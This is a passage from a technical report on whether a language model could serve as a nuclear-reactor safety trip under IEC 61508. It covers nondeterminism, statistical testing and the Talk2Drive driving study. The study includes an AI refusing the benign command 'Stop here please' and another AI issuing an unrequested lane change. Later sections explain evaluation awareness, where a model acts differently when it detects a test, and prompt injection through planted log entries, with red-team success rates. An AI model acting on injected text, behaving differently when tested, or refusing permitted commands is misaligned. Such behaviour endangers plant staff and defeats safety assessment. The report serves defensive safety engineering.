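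Two leading research teams have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An assessor could accept the tools' results as supplementary evidence for the reactor's trip, but not as the main evidence.

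A model's written reasoning is not a substitute for inspection. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The written reasoning may therefore leave out whatever determined the answer.

This obstacle may be only a practical one, because an inspector with a copy of the model can read every parameter and lacks only a method for interpreting them together. TR 5469 mentions extracting knowledge from a model and programming it as traditional software, which would avoid the problem. Engineers could study which phrases the reactor's model responds to and turn them into a list of rules. Reviewers could check the list, but the rules would miss unforeseen wordings, and handling those was the reason for using a language model.

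### Meaningful coverage

IEC 61508 calls for testers to measure how much of the program their tests execute. A typical neural network has hardly any branches, since every message goes through the same long series of multiplications and additions. One test message can therefore execute nearly all the model's code. The owner could then truthfully report almost complete coverage, but this would reveal very little about how the model handles other messages.

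Structural coverage is informative for ordinary software because the structure of the program partly follows the structure of the problem. Trained models mostly lack this correspondence, as TR 5469 points out. More testing cannot create it, so the obstacle to using structural coverage is fundamental.

The alternative is for the tests to cover situations instead of code. TR 5469 asks whether the test data include every relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, all reasonable variations of each scenario, and enough diverse examples of each variation. It also asks whether the results stay the same when the input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant.

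Testers can keep the number of combinations manageable with pairwise testing, which requires only that every pair of values occur together at least once. Suppose the reactor's messages vary by type of cooling fault (four types), style of writing (five), writer's job (three) and channel (two), which makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. Twenty well-chosen messages are enough to cover every pair, such as slang with a blocked return line. For more serious risks, TR 5469 suggests stricter rules, such as covering every group of three values.

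This is sensible because it would reveal whether the testers had forgotten the night shift or a type of fault. But each combination still contains an enormous number of possible sentences, and a model that recognises one slang report of a blocked return line may miss another.

### Determinism is not predictability

A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Language models often appear not to be. Users can set a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each fragment of text. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring fragment, so identical prompts should give identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explained why hosted models still gave different answers in practice.

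Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When the company repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the result was identical every time. This counts against what many people had thought, that the answers varied because the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order.

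The main cause turned out to be changes in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and slightly changes the scores. If two fragments have almost the same score, this can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely.

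Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums, so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the repeated prompt then produced the same answer every time, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42, a slowdown of about 62 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent with the same approach in SGLang, a program for running language models.

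Making answers repeatable can still slow a busy shared server substantially. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer reduced throughput for all 11 requests on the server by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, which processes each prompt on its own and then pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays constant while the model writes. Throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than with the rewritten operations. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem.

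The reactor's owner could solve this more simply by having the plant's own computer process one message at a time, so that no other requests can change the batch. The hardware and software must also stay the same, because Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover different processors, software versions or number formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can noticeably change a model's responses. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, because they write out intermediate steps before answering and a small early difference can grow over those steps. Replacing the graphics card with a newer version would therefore be a modification that requires new tests.

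Determinism lets engineers reproduce a failure and repeat a test exactly, but it does not make the answers correct. Suppose a model must choose between "trip" and "don't trip", and it gives "trip" a score of 0.93 for the message "cooling pump has stopped" and 0.46 for "pump's conked out again". It will trip on the first message and fail to trip on the second every time, although both report the same fault.

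This happens because training fits the model's scores to examples. It does not guarantee that two sentences with the same meaning get the same score, and each wording starts the calculation from different numbers. Under IEC 61508, the missed message is a systematic failure because it recurs whenever somebody uses that wording. TR 5469 notes that a deterministic model can therefore look probabilistic from the outside. Researchers have shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can produce a vastly different output, and TR 5469 adds that ordinary noise may sometimes have a similar effect.

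The owner can reduce the danger by making the model trip whenever the score for "trip" exceeds 0.05. This would catch the message about the lie-down, but it would also cause more false trips. Testers can also reword each message without changing its meaning and check that the answer stays the same, a technique called metamorphic testing. Both measures help, but neither shows how the model will respond to untested wording. Engineers have largely solved the practical problem of determinism, but unpredictability on open text remains a fundamental problem as long as no method covers untested messages.

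### Bounded response time, and the Talk2Drive study

A correct answer is useless if it comes too late, so IEC 61508 includes techniques that guarantee a maximum response time, which TR 5469 lists as applicable to AI. The time a language model takes depends mostly on the length of its input and the number of fragments it writes. The reactor's owner could limit the length of messages and allow only a one-fragment answer. A separate timer could also trip the reactor if no valid answer arrived within, say, 30 seconds, so that a delay would cause a needless shutdown instead of a dangerous failure. Response time is only a practical obstacle, since operators have minutes to respond to lost cooling.

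Drivers have much less time. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested Talk2Drive, an existing open-source system. A speech recogniser turns the driver's words into text. A language model interprets the text and chooses a command, which the system executes to control the vehicle.

For each of four models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. They measured the delay and compared the model's chosen command with the one Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules would have selected.

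| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The delays, except Gemini's mean, include speech recognition, which averaged 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 51 metres during GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean delay, 128 metres during its longest delay, and almost 3 kilometres during Gemini's longest delay. The researchers abandoned a test of a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because the model was too slow.

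When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, a failure unrelated to speed. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers treat this refusal as a conflict between that training and the vehicle's safety. In another case, the speech recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", but Claude Opus 4.5 still commanded a change to the left lane.

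Feakins and colleagues also set out how a manufacturer would have to argue that such a system will not delay the steering. They divided the argument into a part about response time and a part about whether the model acts as people intend. They found gaps in both parts. For example, it was unclear how a safety monitor for the model's output would work.

The researchers stress that the agreement rates do not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", the keyword rules chose a change to the left lane, and all four models agreed. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rules chose a change to the right lane, while GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed, which may well have been better. Thirty commands are also too few to estimate how often failures occur, and newer models have replaced all four. The study does show that these failures can happen, which was its only aim.

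Its conclusion that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars goes further than the evidence from two models in one prototype. A small model running in the vehicle might be much faster, but the designer would still have to guarantee its longest delay, not just a good average. The reactor's owner can handle refusals easily by having the system treat anything other than "do not trip" as a command to trip.

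### Controlled modification and the supply problem

If the owner keeps a fixed copy of the model, ordinary version control can cover its parameters, its instructions and the software that runs it. Retraining is harder to control. When engineers change one module of the pressure trip, they use an impact analysis to find which other modules to check. Retraining a language model may change its response to any message, so the owner would have to repeat every test. Repeating the tests is expensive but possible, and the owner can avoid much of the expense by correcting known mistakes with fixed rules outside the model instead of retraining it.

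A model that never changes can also become less accurate when the plant changes. TR 5469 distinguishes two forms of this. In data drift, the inputs begin to differ from the training data, for example when new contractors use different names for the equipment. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, once the plant has a second cooling pump, a report that the first has stopped no longer means that cooling is lost. The owner would need to list such events in advance as reasons to review the model.

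A more serious difficulty is that the owner did not make the model. Feakins and colleagues distinguish upstream assurance, which concerns the general-purpose model and its developer, from downstream assurance, which concerns its use in a particular system. Car makers traditionally require suppliers of learned components to document their choices from data collection to testing. A company that buys access to a general-purpose model has no control over its training data or how it was trained, and sees few technical details. The company can add instructions in plain language, but the model may not follow them. It can sometimes train the model further, but Feakins and colleagues cite research in which seemingly harmless extra training had unintended effects.

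A supplier that runs the model remotely may also update or withdraw it. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none. Missing code or data may explain some of these failures. But the developer of a safety function must be able to rebuild an earlier version exactly, and access to a remote service does not guarantee that.

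The best reply is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. This prevents unwanted updates, but the owner would usually still lack the development records an assessor would need if the owner tried to justify the model as existing software. A supplier could provide those records under contract, along with a frozen version and a safety manual. The obstacles are commercial and practical, and a developer of general-purpose models may see little reason to overcome them for a few chemical plants.

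### Class II or class III?

TR 5469 gives two worked examples of class II, in which additional methods make up for what existing standards lack. Both are neural networks inside a safety function, so a model is not in class III merely because it is a neural network. One network estimates distances from a mobile robot's camera images, and conventional software then stops the robot if something is too close. Engineers can check such a network's estimates against measured distances.

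The case for placing the other network, which recognises pedestrians, in class II is weaker. As ways to specify the training data, TR 5469 lists manual curation and active learning, in which the model helps select the examples that people label. Naming a method does not show that it is good enough. If it did, the message-reading trip would also be in class II, because its owner could name double labelling, pairwise tests and reworded messages.

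However, the definition of class II also requires the methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. By that standard, a general language model that reads free text currently belongs in class III. Its owner can fix the version, limit the response time and repeat the tests after every change, but has no accepted method for showing that the model will interpret new wordings correctly as often as the trip requires.

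The phrase "necessary risk reduction" also suggests that the class may depend on how much the plant relies on the model. A frozen model that reads short messages from a known crew and has two possible outputs might qualify for class II if it had to reduce the risk only by a factor of ten, but fall into class III if it had to meet the reactor's factor of 200. The classification table in TR 5469 doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the definition allows it.

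Statistical evidence is the most likely way to move a language model into class II. TR 5469 allows developers to use a confidence interval for the error rate in their justification if the test data are similar enough to the inputs in service. Assessors would have to agree on how to show that similarity for messages and how far such evidence can replace a specification and a review of the structure. An interpretability method that worked for every message in a defined domain would also move the model into class II, but greater accuracy alone would not.

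## How much testing would show that a model fails rarely enough?

Statistical testing avoids the problem of inspecting a language model, because testers need only its inputs and outputs. They send the message-reading trip reports of lost cooling, count how often it fails to shut the reactor down, and calculate how high its PFD could still be. This takes surprisingly few tests.

### Counting failure-free tests

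Suppose the trip has a PFD of p. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the reactor's limit of 0.005, a run of 598 successes has a probability of just under 0.05, and a worse trip would be even less likely to manage it. Testers who see 598 successes and no failures can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 0.005. For other limits, they need

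(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3 / p.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure, not this particular trip. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that it means software with too high a PFD would pass every test at most 5 per cent of the time.

By the same reasoning, a continuous function needs about 3 / λ hours of testing without a failure, where λ is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table uses the upper limit of each SIL.

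| Target | PFD limit | Tests, no failure | Tests, one failure allowed | Failure-free hours, continuous function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 3 million |
| Reactor trip | 0.005 | 598 | 947 | – |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 300 million |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives rounded versions of the failure-free figures. For 99 per cent confidence, its multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3, which raises the reactor's count to about 920.

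The standard's own table, from an annex to IEC 61508, is stricter. It lists 3,000 failure-free demands for SIL 2 (reproduced in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*), which is enough to show a PFD of 0.001, at the better end of the SIL 2 band. The proven-in-use figure for a continuous SIL 2 function is 30 million hours and not 3 million because it is also based on the better end of the band.

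If the trip fails once, 598 tests are no longer enough. The probability of at most one failure is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 0.05 only after 947 tests. The testers must decide beforehand to allow one failure, since otherwise they could keep adding tests until the result suited them. If the owner retrains the model to correct the missed message, the testers normally have to start again because it is a different model.

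A model that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. Even a model with a PFD of 0.001, five times better than necessary, would pass all 598 tests only 55 per cent of the time, while one with a PFD of 0.0001 would pass 94 per cent of the time. The model also needs more tests if the relays and valves use up most of the trip's allowance. With the single-channel hardware described earlier, the model's share was only about 0.0006, which would take some 5,000 tests to show.

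A model that trips the reactor on every message would pass all of these tests, so the owner also has to measure false trips. The owner can use the shift log for this. If the crew writes 100 ordinary messages a day, three years of the log contain about 109,500. If the model trips on none of them, the owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it would cause less than one needless shutdown a year, provided that future messages resemble past ones.

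An ordinary test laboratory could do all this. If the model takes three seconds per message, 598 tests would take half an hour and the number needed for SIL 4 would take about 25 hours. Writing and labelling the messages would take far longer.

### The classic argument against testing

Two well-known papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot show the reliability that critical software needs. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this target would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testers with one copy would wait over a million years for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

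Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone with no prior opinion should expect from software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Anyone who wants much more assurance than this must start with strong, well-founded beliefs about the software.

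A developer's record of success is limited evidence that its next project will succeed. If all n earlier projects succeeded and we start with no opinion about the method, the next has an expected probability of success of (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give about 92 per cent, and even that assumes the new project is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate the reliability that aircraft need.

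Correcting faults as they appear also becomes steadily less productive. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. A language model's developers would probably have the same experience, correcting its errors on common ways of reporting a stopped pump long before they found its errors on unusual ones.

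The argument is much weaker for the reactor trip, because the trip has a modest target and rare demands. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. For their aircraft target, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need 16 days of testing. They warn that slower systems usually take longer per input and that testers also need time to check the answers. But the reactor trip faces one demand in ten years, and a laboratory can simulate a demand in seconds. A model that had to guard a machine continuously would be much harder to test, because the 3 million hours of testing for SIL 2 would take 342 years with one copy, or more than three years with 100 copies.

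In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the common reading that it set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can show. Faster computers had made much larger simulated tests possible, and they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judgement of each answer can be trusted. These are the main doubts when the system being tested is a language model.

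### Do the tests match real demands?

The calculation applies to the plant only if each kind of demand is as frequent in the tests as in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match must be exact. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The combination never occurred in the software's operating history, so the record looks excellent. If the combination occasionally turns up in a new application, the software will fail each time it does.

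For the reactor, a small gap in the tests could use up the entire allowance. Suppose 1 per cent of real reports use wording that the testers never thought of, and the model misses half of those. These misses alone would produce a PFD of 0.005, and no number of tests with the other 99 per cent would reveal them.

Waiting for real demands would be the safest way to match real use, but at one every ten years, collecting 598 would take 5,980 years. A thousand similar reactors could supply them in about six years if their crews wrote in the same way and their owners shared the logs. In practice, the testers would have to write most of the reports themselves, perhaps basing them on past incidents and drills. They would have to guess how a frightened technician writes at night, and the 95 per cent confidence doesn't account for the possibility that they guess badly.

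Training can make the same gap worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that continued learning from observations can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. If a model were trained further on the shift log, its training data would contain thousands of routine messages for every report of lost cooling.

Testers can also overlook an input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. For the message-reading trip, the overlooked input might be the date printed above each message, or an instruction elsewhere in the text the model receives.

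### Are the tests independent?

Testers could avoid writing 598 different reports by collecting 30 real ones and having a language model reword each about 20 times, but the 598 results might not give much more information than 30 tests would. If the trip handles one version of a report, it will probably handle many of the others, and if it misses one, it may miss several.

Running the same messages repeatedly is even less useful. A second run adds nothing if the model is deterministic, and if its output varies, repeated runs only measure how consistently it succeeds on those messages, not how it handles other wordings. The York and Jaguar Land Rover study of spoken driving commands used only 30 commands per model. Even if a model had handled all 30 correctly, the result would only have supported a PFD below 0.095, barely within SIL 1. A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 questions would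 support a PFD below 0.006, which is still not enough for the reactor. If the model got 99 per cent right, that upper limit would rise to about 0.021.

Salako and Zhao show how to calculate the effect of dependence. Their model adds a second quantity, λ, which here stands for the probability that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n successes in a row becomes

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

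If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose instead that a trip misses one report in 200 (p = 0.005) and its misses come in clusters, with λ at 0.9. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing all 598 tests, compared with 5 per cent if the tests were independent. The misses are as common overall, but they occur together, so a whole series of tests can easily fall between two clusters.

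Testers can reduce this problem by drawing reports separately, from as many writers, incidents and plants as possible. They should also count all rewordings of one report as a single test unless they can justify counting more.

### Does somebody know the right answer, and does the model stay the same?

Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected. If the person checking the results notices only half of the misses, 598 apparent successes support a PFD of only 0.01, twice the reactor's limit. Checking is easy when testers wrote a message specifically to report lost cooling, but harder with genuine messages, such as the one about a return line that "feels a bit cool". Testers may be tempted to leave out the doubtful cases, but that makes the test easier than real use.

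The model must also begin every test in the same condition. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts its own runs, works correctly 65,535 times in a row, and produces a wrong result when the count goes higher. A language model that keeps earlier messages in its working text similarly depends on its past. The owner could clear that text after every message, but the model might then fail to understand a message such as "it's happened again". The owner could instead let the model read the last hour of the log and treat the whole hour as one input. Every test would then start in the same condition, but each would need a realistic hour of messages.

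A test of 598 messages is small enough to repeat after every change to the model, especially if the owner can reuse the messages. But if developers correct each version using the same messages, the model will eventually perform better on them than on other messages. The owner would need to keep some messages secret from everyone who works on the model.

### What the assessor believes beforehand

The basic calculation uses only the test results. Bayesian methods start with the assessor's probability for each possible PFD and update these probabilities with the results. But few assessors can honestly give a probability for every value. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence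 supports, and the calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

Suppose that before any tests, the reactor's assessor has a confidence of θ that the PFD is at most 0.001. In the worst case, the PFD is either exactly 0.001 or just above the limit of 0.005. After n successes, the confidence that it is within the limit is then at least

θ(0.999)ⁿ / [θ(0.999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.995)ⁿ].

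An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs 187 successes to reach 95 per cent. One who starts at 50 per cent needs 734, and one who starts at 20 per cent needs 1,080. If the assessor believed only, with 80 per cent confidence, that the PFD is at most 0.005, testing would never raise that confidence. The most pessimistic reading puts the PFD either exactly at the limit or very slightly above it, and the assessor cannot distinguish these cases by testing.

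For ordinary software, the assessor can base the initial belief on a reviewed design and a development process that followed the standard. The owner of a general-purpose language model has little such evidence and has to make up for it with more tests. The method at least makes the need for these extra tests explicit.

A single failure can limit the assurance that later successes provide. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability, consistent with the assessor's beliefs, that software will survive a given number of further demands. Suppose the assessor is 70 per cent confident that the PFD is at most 0.0001 and 25 per cent confident that it lies between 0.0001 and 0.001. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the whole 70 per cent is confidence that the software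 never fails, which one failure disproves. The guaranteed probability of surviving the next 100 demands can then never exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, however many successes follow.

Conservative methods still depend on the statistical model. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can significantly affect even conservative results. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor include doubt about independence in the calculation. None of these methods corrects for test messages that don't resemble real ones.

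### The dispute over statistical evidence

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether, commonly because software is deterministic. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, reply that deterministic software can still be unpredictable. The pressure trip's program always treats the same reading in the same way, but nobody knows which readings will arrive. The chance is in the inputs, as it is for a fixed language model.

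Daniels and Tudor's better objection is that the required conditions rarely hold. Besides the counter, they describe a program that fails on 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They also point to aircraft software developed under DO-178B and its successor, standards that do not use software failure rates. In nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to such software failing to implement its requirements correctly, but several accidents had involved software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Daniels and Tudor would therefore put the effort into better requirements and formal methods.

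Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these examples break the rules of the method and so don't count against it. An engineer must first define a trial with a known starting state and a clear result. The counter example has no fixed starting state. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and the tests never included the leap-year date. Ladkin's own example is a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown device, which resets completely after each command. He says UK civil nuclear regulations require statistical evaluation of such systems.

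The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock without memory, and Ladkin agrees that engineers cannot simply take a number from the standard's table. The message-reading trip could meet Ladkin's conditions for the starting state and the result. The condition for the inputs is harder to meet, because an unfamiliar wording could make the trip fail, as 29 February could for the other program.

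The alternative that Daniels and Tudor prefer is also much less useful for a language model. Nobody can write formal requirements for free text or prove that a model meets them, and the good record of aircraft software comes from programs that people specified and reviewed. An owner who rejects statistical evidence would therefore have very little other evidence to rely on.

Ladkin's strongest practical argument concerns software that is proven in use. A company he knows makes sensors whose software has not failed in decades but was written before IEC 61508 existed. Rewriting it to follow the standard would replace a program that has an excellent record with one that has hardly any. Statistical evaluation offers a way to keep the old program. This argument is hard to make for a popular language model, because most of its millions of conversations are unrelated to safety tasks such as controlling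 cooling pumps, and nobody records every mistake. The third edition of IEC 61508 revises the annex on this subject with new wording, explanations and examples, according to the IEC's summary of changes, but these revisions will not provide the missing records.

### When a model can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the trip would treat a message the same way whether it came from a tester or the crew. This is a safe assumption for a pressure trip as long as the readings are the same. But a language model may behave differently if something in the text indicates a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers of leading models have reported signs of it, such as a model remarking that it seems to be in a test, in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests.

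Such a remark does not show that a model would ignore a report of lost cooling outside the laboratory. But if a model does behave differently in tests, running more of them can't correct the estimate of its failure rate. Suppose the model handles every message correctly when it detects a test and misses one report in 50 otherwise. It would pass 598 tests, or 598,000, and still have a PFD of 0.02 in the plant, four times the limit.

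The problem resembles the hidden maintenance mode, and Daniels and Tudor raise similar concerns about secret features that a rare input activates. Ladkin replies that if such inputs turn up at random, the failures they cause are part of the failure rate. That reply doesn't work for evaluation awareness, because the triggering feature appears in nearly every test but in almost no real demands.

This could happen without any intention to deceive on the model's part. Test messages may be tidier than real ones, arrive at regular intervals or all describe emergencies. If training linked such features with careful answers, the model would answer more carefully in tests than in use. The owner can reduce the difference by inserting test reports into the live stream of crew messages at unpredictable times, with the trip command disconnected from the valves. The owner can also ask experienced operators,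 or another program, to pick out the inserted reports. If they can, the tests are not realistic enough. Even if they cannot, the model may still distinguish the reports by patterns they missed.

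## What changes when inputs can manipulate the model?

The failure rates so far are based on the assumption that nobody wants the trip to fail. Crew members may write odd or unclear messages, but they don't choose their words to defeat the model. Manipulation means causing a model to misbehave through the content of its inputs. Someone who attempts it looks for wordings that a random sample of messages would almost never contain.

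### A failure that someone can look for

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, and manipulation does not fit well into either category. It is not a random hardware failure, because no component has broken. It is systematic in that the same text makes a fixed model give the same wrong answer every time. But engineers who put a probability on systematic failures assume that the triggering input turns up by chance, at a rate that tests can estimate. If a person picks the input, the rate depends on what that person knows, wants and is willing to try, so engineers cannot estimate it from a sample of ordinary messages.

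Manipulation could suppress the message-reading trip or provoke it needlessly. A false entry in the shift log saying that the cooling is back to normal, for example, could lead the model to discount a real report of lost cooling, and the trip would then fail dangerously. A false report would cause only a needless shutdown, but anyone able to write such reports could stop production repeatedly, and after several false trips the staff might be tempted to disconnect the model. Adjusting the score at which the model trips cannot solve both problems, because a lower threshold makes a trip harder to suppress but easier to provoke.

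Suppression is also hard to notice. The model usually answers "do not trip", so a manipulated model's output looks normal until the pressure rises and a trip is needed.

Suppose the model and the rest of the trip fail on a share p of ordinary demands. If someone manipulates the model on a share a of all demands, and the manipulation works with probability s, the PFD becomes

(1 − a)p + as.

With p = 0.002 and s = 0.5, the trip stays within its limit of 0.005 only if a is below about 0.006, or one demand in 166. The reactor loses cooling only about five times in fifty years, so we could never confirm from its own history that a is that low.

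An attacker can also create demands. Suppose once in 1,000 years an attacker stopped the cooling and tried to suppress the trip at the same time, again with an even chance of success. The relief valve, which no message can influence, fails on 0.01 of demands. These attacks alone would rupture the vessel 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000005 times a year, which is the maximum the company tolerates.

### Instructions and data in the same channel

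A conventional trip can also receive false information, for example if somebody tampers with the pressure sensor. But its program compares every reading with the same limit. To change the comparison, an attacker has to alter the program or exploit a fault in it.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the crew's messages as one text and calculates its answer from all of it, so one message can change how the model treats the others. Security specialists call this prompt injection, because the text a model receives is called a prompt. The injection is indirect if the text reaches the model through material it processes, such as an email or a log entry, rather than from the user.

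In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director there. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

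A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next fragment from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize its owner's instructions, or mark which text is data. These measures make manipulation harder, but the underlying technology does not enforce the distinction. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

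David C recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting the damage with ordinary programs that restrict what it can do. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. The reactor's owner would have to take this warning seriously, because a model that replaced the pressure trip would leave only the relief valve to prevent a rupture.

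Even a complete fix for prompt injection would not protect the trip from false statements. If a log entry wrongly records that the cooling has returned, a model that correctly treats the entry as data may still rely on it.

### What the tests of 2026 measured

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant checking a user's email. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the model would read, and knew the model's task and the harmful action they had to make it take. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took that action and its final reply concealed it.

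Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rate equals the reactor's limit of 0.005, but that limit applies to each demand, and an attacker may make many attempts before a single demand. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their attack success rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice, because real attackers usually know less about the system. For the reactor, the test was stricter than necessary because it required concealment in the reply, which an attacker would not need.

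Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much test results depend on the attacker. In one test, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked against several models. An attack succeeded if the model followed a planted instruction to take an irreversible, harmful action, such as deleting data or sending it to an outsider. A second test used Shade, an automated attacker, in 40 programming scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, and later built a stronger version with longer and more varied training.

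| Model | Known attacks: success within 1 attempt | Known attacks: success within 15 attempts | Earlier Shade: successful attempts | Stronger Shade: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Opus 5 was the most robust of the three models against the earlier version of Shade but the least robust against the stronger version. A manipulation rate therefore describes a model together with a particular attacker, so engineers can't assign it to the model alone the way they assign a failure rate to a valve.

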